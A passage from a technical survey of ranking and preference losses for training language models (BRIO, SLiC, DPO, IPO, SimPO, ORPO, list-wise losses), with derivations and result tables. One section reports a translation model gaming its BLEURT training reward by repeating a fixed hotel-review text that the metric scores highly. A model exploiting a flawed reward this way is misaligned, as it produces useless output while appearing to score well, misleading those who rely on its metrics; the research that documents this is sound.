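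Adding the reference to the candidates is one way to ensure that each set contains a good one. Shen and colleagues did this and reported significant gains over likelihood training, but Edunov and colleagues found that it could destabilise training. Their model learned to give low probability to nearly everything, with the reference only slightly more probable than the rest, and this ruined the candidates it generated. A relative loss allows this because the model can rank the reference first by lowering the probability of its own candidates instead of raising that of the reference. With online candidates, the problem probably gets worse as training continues, since a damaged model writes worse candidates that are even easier to separate from the reference. Edunov and colleagues therefore left the reference out and used the best candidate as the target.

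It isn't clear why Shen and colleagues avoided the problem. They used 100 random samples, while Edunov and colleagues used at most 16 beam-search results. Shen and colleagues' loss also had an adjustable κ. Either difference could matter, but neither paper tests this.

### Ranking every pair of summaries

*BRIO* produced much larger gains in 2022. With offline candidates, it raised BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/DailyMail from 44.29 to 47.78. It also raised PEGASUS's score on XSum from 47.46 to 49.07, and the score on New York Times articles from 55.78 to 57.75. The CNN/DailyMail score rose with γ, the weight on the ranking loss, from 46.01 at γ = 1 to 47.22 at 10 and 47.78 at 100, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000. The best model needed less than one pass through the training data.

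The trained model also handled wider searches better. Liu and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail at several beam widths:

| Beam width | BART | *BRIO* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

BART's summaries got worse as beam search found more probable ones, the same failure Koehn and Knowles found in translation. After ranking training, the more probable summaries were slightly better on average. This is more direct evidence that the training fixed how the model orders summaries than the higher score at beam width 4, which could also come from a general shift toward text that scores well on ROUGE.

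When two candidates differed greatly in quality, *BRIO* gave the better one the higher probability in 79.6% of cases, compared with 54.8% for BART, but it still ranked similar candidates poorly. Across each model's own 16 candidates, the average rank correlation between probability and ROUGE-1 was only 0.18 for *BRIO* and 0.05 for BART, where 1 would be a perfect match. On candidates from PEGASUS, the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.28.

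Liu and colleagues used ROUGE both to order the candidates and to evaluate the model, so some of the improvement could have come from exploiting ROUGE's weaknesses. To check this, they ordered the candidates with BERTScore instead, which compares words using a neural network's representations of their meaning. The resulting model scored 47.53 on ROUGE-1, nearly as high as before, so most of the gain does not depend on ordering the candidates by ROUGE. However, both metrics still define quality as similarity to the reference.

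Ranking also removed an error that BART had learned from its training data. Some reference summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links, and BART produced it in 96 of 11,490 test summaries. *BRIO* never did, probably because candidates with the phrase tended to rank low. The error affected fewer than 1% of summaries, so removing it accounts for little of the overall gain.

Liu and colleagues then used the trained model to generate new candidates and trained on those. ROUGE-1 rose from 47.78 to 48.01, which fits the evidence from translation that fresh candidates help.

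### Which loss works best

Zhao and colleagues compared four losses on a version of the summarisation model PEGASUS with about 500 million parameters. They used summed log-probabilities, 15 offline candidates from beam search and a likelihood anchor, and tuned the learning rate and any margin separately for each loss. The gains below are relative improvements over SFT in the average of three ROUGE scores across four summarisation datasets.

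| Loss | What sets the margin | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rank | A constant | 4.27% |
| Pairwise margin | Difference in quality | 3.63% |
| List-wise rank, as in *BRIO* | Distance in rank | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | No margin | 3.47% |

Because pairwise rank did best overall, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the quality differences. The evidence for this is thin. The list-wise loss also uses only the order, and it did no better than expected reward. Pairwise rank also had the lowest ROUGE-1 of the four losses on one dataset of Reddit post summaries. Edunov and colleagues had found the opposite result in translation, where expected risk, which is expected reward with the sign reversed, did best and the margin losses did worst.

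The starting model mattered at least as much as the loss. When Zhao and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint with the best perplexity instead of the best ROUGE score, the gain from expected-reward training rose from 3.96% to 4.93%. This increase was larger than the gap between the best and worst losses. Label smoothing had a similar effect in translation, where a starting model with better-spread probabilities gained more from sequence training.

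The method of generating candidates made less difference. Ordinary beam search gave a gain of 3.70%, random sampling from the more probable tokens 3.51%, and diverse beam search 3.26%.

SLiC also made length normalisation nearly unnecessary when generating text. The SFT model's average score fell by 5.15% without it. The SLiC model's gain over SFT was 3.31% without normalisation and 3.42% with it. The training loss used sums that were not normalised by length, so the model had learned to correct for length in its probabilities.

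SLiC's gains over SFT persisted from 50 million to 2 billion parameters but varied widely between tasks. At 2 billion, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.31 to 47.97 on CNN/DailyMail but only from 49.57 to 49.77 on XSum. The SLiC models in this comparison also used a beam size of 10, compared with 5 for the SFT models.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes SLiC-HF, a version of the pairwise hinge for human feedback, which users of the open-source training library TRL can still select as the "hinge" loss. This version scores a sequence by its log-probability ratio to a reference model instead of its plain log-probability.

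### Training without an anchor

*BRIO* and SLiC disagree on whether a ranking loss needs an anchor. In *BRIO*, Liu and colleagues state that a model trained on the ranking loss alone can no longer generate summaries, because generation also depends on predicting each token accurately. They used this model only to choose among summaries that BART had written, where it reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.28. Their code release also has separate checkpoints for generating and ranking. They report no scores for text that the ranking-only model wrote, so it's unclear how badly it fails.

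Zhao and colleagues removed the anchor and generated summaries as usual. The gain over SFT was still 3.48%, compared with 4.06% with a likelihood anchor and 4.09% with a KL anchor, so about 85% of the benefit remained. The comparison with the KL anchor is less secure because the Reddit scores with and without it are identical to the second decimal on all three ROUGE measures, which may be a copying error. The difference between those two runs therefore comes only from the other three datasets.

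The earlier translation results support SLiC on this point. Expected risk alone scored 32.45 BLEU, above the 32.21 of label smoothing, though the weighted combination reached 32.85. A model trained on a sequence loss without a likelihood term can therefore still generate text, at least for a time. The *BRIO* results also show that the likelihood term can be weaker than the ranking term. At γ = 1,000, the best candidate's pairs can together exert a force of about 4, against 1 for the likelihood term, and the model still wrote better summaries than BART.

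Neither group tested why their results differ, so any explanation has to be inferred from the settings. One possible explanation is the form of the loss. On CNN/DailyMail, *BRIO* requires a gap of about 54 in sequence log-probability between the best and worst of 16 equally long summaries, while the final SLiC models required 10. A log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit, so a model will probably create much of a wide gap by lowering the log-probabilities of the weaker summaries. Because those summaries share many words and phrases with the good ones, the good ones could become less likely too. However, the same calculation for 30-token summaries on XSum gives a gap of only about 12, close to SLiC's margin, and Liu and colleagues make no exception for that dataset. Zhao and colleagues also don't give the margin for their run without an anchor.

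The candidates probably explain less, since both groups generated about the same number offline from a fine-tuned model. *BRIO* may have had stranger candidates because it used diverse beam search, but switching to that method made little difference in the anchored SLiC runs.

The stopping point could matter more. If a model will only rank summaries, training can continue long after its own writing has deteriorated, because checkpoint selection doesn't penalise bad text. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes unanchored training of translation models with expected risk, using a different quality measure as the target in each run. For English to German, BERTScore peaked after 100 steps when it was the target, and BLEU rose slightly. When the target was BLEURT, a neural network that predicts human ratings, BLEURT peaked after 5,750 steps, by which point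 it had risen by 15% and BLEU had fallen to zero.

By then the model was answering 689 of about 3,000 test sentences with the same German text praising a hotel's location and staff. BLEURT scored this text between 0.83 and 0.90 even against references such as "123" and "a". Hotel reviews were common in the training data, so the model could easily reach this text. Before the collapse, the run had improved on two other neural measures, though BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score would therefore have selected the collapsed model over an earlier one that was usable despite its mixed scores.

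Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by including token-level likelihood in the loss. When it made up 40% to 60% of the loss, BLEU stayed stable and the neural measures improved. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together also prevented the collapse without any likelihood term, so a better quality measure can partly replace that term. The failure also differs from the one that Liu and colleagues describe. The translation model wrote roughly grammatical text that exploited a flaw in BLEURT, while *BRIO* ranked a fixed set of candidates by ROUGE. The experiment makes the stopping point a plausible explanation for the disagreement but does not settle it. Generating summaries from the ranking-only *BRIO* model at intervals during training would test this explanation directly.

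Recent work on DPO suggests that the best anchor can be weak. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a likelihood term for the preferred completion to the DPO loss and tests weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5, the two terms are about equally large when training begins. The best weight on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, was 0.03, which makes the anchor initially about 6% as large as the preference loss. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a similar term gave a model with 500 million parameters modest gains on school mathematics problems but no consistent benefit on summarisation. DPO already measures each completion against a frozen reference model, so a separate anchor may add less.

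## Preference losses relative to a reference model

DPO's reference model comes from the KL penalty in RLHF. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the formula for the model that maximizes the RLHF objective and solved it for the reward. This lets a developer fit the language model directly to preference pairs. Later losses kept this approach but changed the score, the shape of the penalty or the reference model.

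### Deriving the DPO loss

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both terms are averages over completions that the model π writes, so they can share one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

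The numerator is the completion's reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Over all completions these products add up to some total Z(x), usually not 1. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

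The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give the full proof in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

Suppose the reference model gives the completions A, B and C from before sequence log-probabilities of −6, −4 and −5, and judges prefer A to C three times out of four. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward exceeds C's by log 3, or about 1.10. The reference model makes A 0.37 times as probable as C. With β = 1, the optimal model multiplies that ratio by 3, making A about 1.10 times as probable as C. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the multiplier to 3¹⁰, which makes A about 22,000 times as probable as C, even though judges prefer A only three times out of four.

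Nobody can compute π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible completion. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the probability that a judge prefers one completion to the other, written entirely in terms of the optimal model and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown π* with the model in training and take the negative logarithm:

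$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO is therefore also a form of maximum likelihood, but it is fitted to judges' choices between texts rather than to the tokens of a chosen text. The same steps work for rankings of more than two completions. A reward written as a log-probability ratio can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model could. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written this way, up to a constant for each prompt, and that constant changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model.

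### What the update does

The loss is easier to follow with a symbol for the gain g, the amount by which the preferred completion's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began. The DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βg)), and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big]$$

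A training step moves in the direction of the bracketed term, which pushes the likelihood of the preferred completion up and that of the rejected one down. The weight σ(−βg) is the probability that the current model, treated as a reward model, assigns to the judge preferring the rejected completion. It starts at 0.5 for every pair, shrinks as the prediction improves, and grows toward 1 if the prediction gets worse. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without the weight can make the language model degenerate.

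With β = 0.1, the three pairs look like this:

| Pair (better, worse) | Lead in the reference model | DPO loss at the start | Gain at which the two are equally probable | DPO loss at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −2 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.598 |
| A, C | −1 | 0.693 | 1 | 0.644 |
| B, C | +1 | 0.693 | −1 | 0.744 |

At the start of training the gain is zero, so every pair has a loss of log 2, regardless of which completion the model finds more probable. DPO therefore gives the pair B and C the same weight as A and B, even though the reference model already orders B and C correctly. Raising A's log-ratio by 1 relative to C's only makes the two equally probable, and it lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.693 to 0.644. A developer therefore cannot tell from the loss value which completion is more probable.

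DPO also keeps raising the probability of A relative to C long after their order is right. The weight on the pair falls to 0.1 only after a gain of about 22, when A is more than a billion times as probable as C. Both completions can become less probable in the meantime, as with any loss on score differences.

### Five losses side by side

SLiC-HF applies the hinge loss from the previous section to human preferences. Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps DPO's log-ratios but changes the penalty. SimPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) drop the reference model, and ORPO also merges preference training with SFT. The table shows each loss applied to the three pairs before any training, using the formulas Meng and colleagues collected.

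| Loss | Score of a completion | Penalty on the difference | A, B | A, C | B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | Sequence log-probability | Hinge with margin 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| DPO | Log-ratio to the reference model, times 0.1 | Logistic | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| IPO | Log-ratio to the reference model | Squared distance from a target of 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token, times 2 | Logistic with margin 1 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 3.05 |
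| ORPO | Log-odds of the average token probability | Logistic | 0.43 | 1.11 | 1.55 |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each loss has its own scale. The table leaves out the token-level likelihood on the preferred completion that SLiC-HF and ORPO also include. Among the losses without a reference model, SLiC-HF's hinge is zero for the pair B and C, while SimPO and ORPO penalise that pair most because C has the higher average log-probability per token. If the hinge used log-ratios, as the TRL version does, all three pairs would also start with the same loss.

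**IPO.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to address a failure that arises when every label for a pair favours the same completion. The Bradley–Terry model can predict a preference with probability 1 only if the reward difference is infinite. The optimal model then gives the losing completion zero probability for any positive β, so the KL penalty has no effect. Small samples make this common. If 80% of judges prefer one completion, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair.

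IPO replaces the unbounded reward with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. In its objective, a completion's value is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn competitor, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. On preference pairs this becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(g - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where g is the same gain as in DPO. The loss falls until the gain reaches 1/(2τ) and rises again beyond that. In an example with two completions, a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5 and judges who always prefer the first, DPO's optimum gives the first a probability of 1 for every τ. IPO gives it 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained tiny models on three completions with a complete ranking. In ten runs per setting, DPO always converged to the top completion alone, and IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty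 was strong. These experiments involved no language model.

A fixed target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. With τ = 1 the target gain is 0.5, so A, which starts 1 behind C, still trails by 0.5 when the loss reaches zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that whenever the reference model favours the rejected completion by more than 1/(2τ), perfect IPO training leaves the pair in the wrong order. IPO's optimum also depends on which completions people compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this explicit by separating the distribution of competitors from the reference model in the formula. A completion has a high average win rate when its competitors are weak, so changing the pool of competitors can change the result even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

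**SimPO.** When a model generates text, the reference model plays no part. Meng and colleagues object that DPO therefore trains a quantity that differs from the one used in generation, which they take to be roughly the average log-probability. SimPO uses that average as its score. It also avoids the memory and computing cost of a second model, and adds a margin γ that the preferred completion's score should clear:

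$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred completion meets the margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher, which is exactly A's lead over B. For two completions of 300 tokens, that is a difference of 150 in sequence log-probability, so on long texts the margin requires a much larger total difference than its value suggests. Output quality first improved and then declined as they raised the margin.

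SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured a low KL divergence from the starting model, and they attribute this to small learning rates, varied training data and the general robustness of large models. SimPO users therefore depend on training settings to limit divergence, whereas DPO's loss is meant to limit it directly.

**ORPO.** Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a problem in SFT. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the preferred completions in a dialogue dataset, and the log-probabilities of the rejected completions rose too. Some ended up above the preferred ones. Their loss adds a comparison to ordinary SFT:

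$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^+)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^-)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}$$

Here p̄ is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. For A it is 0.22, so A's odds are 0.29, about half of C's 0.58. Dividing by 1 − p̄ multiplies each completion's gradient by 1/(1 − p̄), which is 1.3 for A and would be 10 at p̄ = 0.9. The factor is therefore largest for completions to which the model already assigns high probability, although Hong and colleagues say the opposite at one point.

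ORPO is meant to remove the need for a separate SFT stage and a reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, its 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 12.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, slightly more than the 11.0% of Zephyr β, which started from the same base model and went through SFT and DPO. The comparison is loose because the two models trained on different data. In the ORPO paper's controlled run, SFT followed by DPO on Llama 2 produced text that could not be evaluated, so the settings for that baseline were probably poor.

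### A controlled comparison

Each new loss came with results in which it beat the older ones. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight losses, using the same base model, SFT and preference data, and tests for all of them in each setting. For every loss, they tried at least six values of β, each with four learning rates, and kept the best combination.

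Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with a baseline's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. The table also includes earlier results from Meng and colleagues, who started from two versions of Mistral 7B, a freshly trained SFT model and a released chat model.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, fresh SFT (2024) | Mistral 7B, chat model (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B, common conditions (2025) |
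|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 17.1% | 10.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 28.3% |

In 2024, SimPO was about 10 points ahead of IPO with a fresh SFT model and about 12 points ahead with the chat model. In 2025, the four losses were within 1.4 points of one another, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8. Tuning may not account for all of the change, because the base models differ and Meng and colleagues had also tuned their baselines. Still, a 10-point advantage that disappears on another model of similar size is weak evidence that the loss itself is better.

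ORPO did this well only after Gorbatovski and colleagues changed it. They added a separate SFT stage, removed the likelihood term from the preference stage and multiplied the log-odds by an adjustable β. To isolate the effect of the SFT stage, they used the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, for both stages, so the extra stage added no new examples. They made the same changes to aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), which raises the odds of the preferred completion and lowers those of the rejected one in two separate terms.

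| Training on UltraFeedback | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, starting from the base model | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT, then the full loss with its likelihood term | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT, then the preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

SFT alone reached 6.7%, and SFT followed by DPO reached 23.4%. The separate SFT stage added 9.3 points to ORPO and 1.9 to ASFT, but only when the second stage left out the likelihood term. This fits the previous section's finding that the best anchor for DPO was weak. ORPO's likelihood term had at least as much weight as its preference term in every setting tested, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from a much smaller likelihood weight.

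Tuning β had a similarly large effect. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised ORPO by a further 3.5 points and ASFT by 8.3 compared with β = 1. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points to 87.2%, only a few points behind most other losses. A comparison without tuning would have greatly understated ASFT's performance on this task.

A proof by Gorbatovski and colleagues provides one reason why tuned losses perform similarly. As β approaches zero, the gradients of IPO, SimPO and three other losses point in the same direction as DPO's. When β is small, the logistic weight stays near 0.5 and IPO's target is far away, so each loss weights all pairs about equally. At larger β, the directions can differ.

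One study found a difference between pairwise and pointwise losses. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, depends on the gap between two completions' scores, while a pointwise loss, such as ASFT, sets a target for each completion independently.

| Setting | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 3B, GPT-4 win rate | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, 3B | 10.6–11.4% | 10.3–10.6% |
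| AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 26.8–28.3% | 20.8–23.2% |
| Arena-Hard, 8B | 19.0–21.5% | 13.5–17.3% |

At 3 billion parameters, there was no clear gap between pairwise and pointwise losses, and a pointwise loss had the best result on summaries. At 8 billion, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both tests. The pairwise group includes losses with and without a reference model, so the choice of score mattered less than whether the loss was pairwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that larger models have the capacity to use pairwise signals, and a toy experiment with small networks showed the same pattern. But the two language models differ in Llama release as well as size. Cal-DPO, which is in the pointwise group, also contains DPO's pairwise term alongside its two separate goals, so the two groups are not fully distinct. The result needs repeating at other sizes and with other data before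 it is treated as a rule.

### Where preference training comes in a recipe

These results support the usual order in published recipes, which is SFT followed by a preference loss. Meng and colleagues follow it in their fresh-SFT setup, training first on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and then on UltraFeedback. They also apply a preference loss to released chat models, which may already have had a full round of RLHF that their developers did not document.

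A modest amount of SFT seems to be enough to make comparisons between answers useful for training. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT models on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat's 207,865 examples and then applied each preference loss. Every loss gave worse results when applied to the raw base model than after full SFT. But 10% of the data gave nearly the same final result as all of it, and increasing the share from 3% to 5% could more than double the win rate.

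Where RLHF is an option, it competes with DPO for the second stage.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO share an optimum if a finite reward function minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference probabilities and RLHF uses that function, with the same reference model and β as DPO. This holds even when the judges' preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case both methods inherit the same misfit.

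The proof uses the correspondence derived above between reward functions and models. Every reward function has an optimal model, whose DPO loss equals the reward function's Bradley–Terry loss, and every model is optimal for some reward function. If a reward function minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, its optimal model therefore minimizes the DPO loss, because any model with a lower DPO loss would be optimal for a reward function with a lower Bradley–Terry loss.

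This argument assumes that the model can represent any distribution and is trained without error on the true preference probabilities. It also assumes that the comparisons cover every completion the reference model can produce. Suppose there are three completions and judges compare only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the third could have a probability of 1% or 90% without changing the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this for IPO, and it also applies to DPO because its loss depends on the same ratio. RLHF has no labels for the third completion either, but its KL penalty covers everything the model writes.

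Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give every preferred completion a higher probability than its rejected partner. This condition can fail. If judges prefer A to C three times out of four and β = 2, the optimal lead is −1 + 1.10/2, or −0.45, and C remains about 1.6 times as probable as A. Yang and colleagues argue that when the condition fails, DPO optimizes an advantage over the reference model instead of the RLHF objective.

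But DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in this example. A quarter of the labels favour C, so the expected DPO loss is lowest when σ(βg) = 0.75, which gives a gain of 0.55 and the same lead of −0.45. The proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues does not require the preferred completion to be more probable. A developer can use the new condition to determine when the shared optimum orders a pair as the judges do, but the condition does not distinguish DPO from RLHF.

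Yang and colleagues raise a practical problem with training speed. DPO's weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, but it shrinks as a pair improves on the reference model, even if the order is still wrong. With β = 0.1, the weight for A and C has fallen only to 0.48 when the two become equally likely. If the reference model had favoured the rejected completion by 20 in log-probability, the weight would be 0.12 at that point. A short training run could easily stop before such a pair changes order. To fix this, they add a constraint to the RLHF objective so that the target margin cannot be negative.

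### Where the two methods part

When labels are one-sided, the best reward is no longer finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model or stop its training early, which keeps its rewards moderate enough for the KL penalty to still have an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

RLHF and DPO can also perform differently when the reward model or the language model cannot represent its ideal solution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and compares the two methods by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

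| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Language model cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

If only the language model is too limited to represent the optimal policy, RLHF still learns the true reward and then searches for the best available model. DPO finds the model whose log-ratios best explain the comparisons, which may not be the one with the highest value. Generating new pairs during training does not always close this gap. If only the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, RLHF loses information when fitting it, a step DPO skips.

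Shi and colleagues think the language model's task is usually harder than the reward model's. A reward model scores a finished completion. In DPO, the language model has to encode the same preference in the probability of every token, so its probabilities at each position must reflect how good the likely continuations are. This may explain why a small reward model can be used to train a large language model, as in OpenAI's 2022 work, which used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter language model.

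The more complicated target can also take more examples to learn. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token completions in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. From n comparisons, a reward model can reach a squared error of order k log d / n, while DPO's is of order d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the first is about 14 times smaller, up to constants. But this advantage relies on an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical. For the computationally efficient alternative, the paper proves only a bound of order √(k log d / n), which is looser than the d/n bound for DPO in the range where DPO's lower bound applies. A gap can therefore exist, but it remains open whether ordinary reward-model training benefits from it.

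Experiments by Shi and colleagues give this some support. They used GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and took the true rewards from a second model. They weakened the language model by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better when only the language model was weak, and DPO did better when the reward model or both models were weak. In these runs DPO trained on newly generated pairs. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 fixed pairs, an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit one, especially when data were scarce. The experiments are small by current standards, with three runs per setting.

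By contrast, the original DPO results from 2023 favoured DPO over RLHF. The RLHF runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. When a judge compared Reddit summaries with human-written references, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, without further training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the references and PPO 26%.

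A weak reward model cannot fully explain DPO's 2023 lead over PPO, although Shi and colleagues attribute the lead to it. In a test on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues gave one version of PPO the true reward, a sentiment classifier that had also labelled DPO's training pairs. Across 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO still obtained more reward at the same KL divergence. PPO's shortfall in this test must therefore have come from its optimisation or its settings. The equivalence theorem assumes both methods reach their optimum, and at least one of them did not in this experiment.

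## Losses over ranked lists of three or more completions

Preference data often comes as rankings of three or more completions, each of which contains more than one comparison. Liu and colleagues point out in *LiPO* that a person who has read a long prompt can rank several answers to it with little extra effort, and that a model can easily sample many completions of one prompt. Developers who use DPO usually reduce these lists to pairs, often keeping only the best and worst completions. Since 2023, researchers have also trained on whole lists, mostly with losses from the search-engine literature.

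### Pairs, permutations and weighted pairs

Each loss below uses a score for every completion. Unless noted otherwise, this is DPO's score, which is β times the log of the ratio between the completion's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the sequence log-probability of A by 2 and of B by 1, and left C's unchanged. The scores of A, B and C are then 0.2, 0.1 and 0. These scores match the human ranking, although B still has the highest log-probability, now −3.

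The simplest way to use a list is to sum a pairwise penalty over all its pairs, as the list-wise hinge loss of *BRIO* and SLiC does. A list of K completions has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the example has 3 and a list of eight has 28.

The Plackett–Luce model instead treats the ranking as a single outcome. A judge picks the best completion from the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage a completion's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score:

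$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

In the example, the judge picks A first with probability 0.367 and then B over C with probability 0.525. The whole order therefore has probability 0.193, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 1.646. If all three scores were equal, each of the six possible orders would have probability 1/6, and the loss would be 1.792. Search researchers call this loss ListMLE. With two completions, the judge makes only one real choice, and the loss is the same as DPO's.

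The all-pairs and Plackett–Luce losses depend only on the order. Other losses also use labels ψ that measure how good each completion is. Softmax cross-entropy turns the labels into target shares:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j \psi_j}\,\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for completions A, B and C give targets of 60%, 33% and 7%. The loss is lowest when A's score is 0.59 above B's and B's is 1.61 above C's, and larger leads increase it.

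LambdaLoss keeps the pairs but weights each one by how much its order matters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i - G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|$$

The gain G = 2^ψ − 1 measures a completion's quality. The discount D = log₂(1 + τ) grows with τ, the completion's position when the list is sorted by the model's own scores. Changing the base of the logarithm would multiply every weight by the same constant. The sum of the gains, each divided by its discount, is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search results that is higher when good items are near the top. In the example, the gains are 0.866, 0.414 and 0.072, and the values of 1/D for the three positions are 1, 0.631 and 0.5.

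| Pair | Difference in gain | Difference in position value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.452 | 0.369 | 0.167 |
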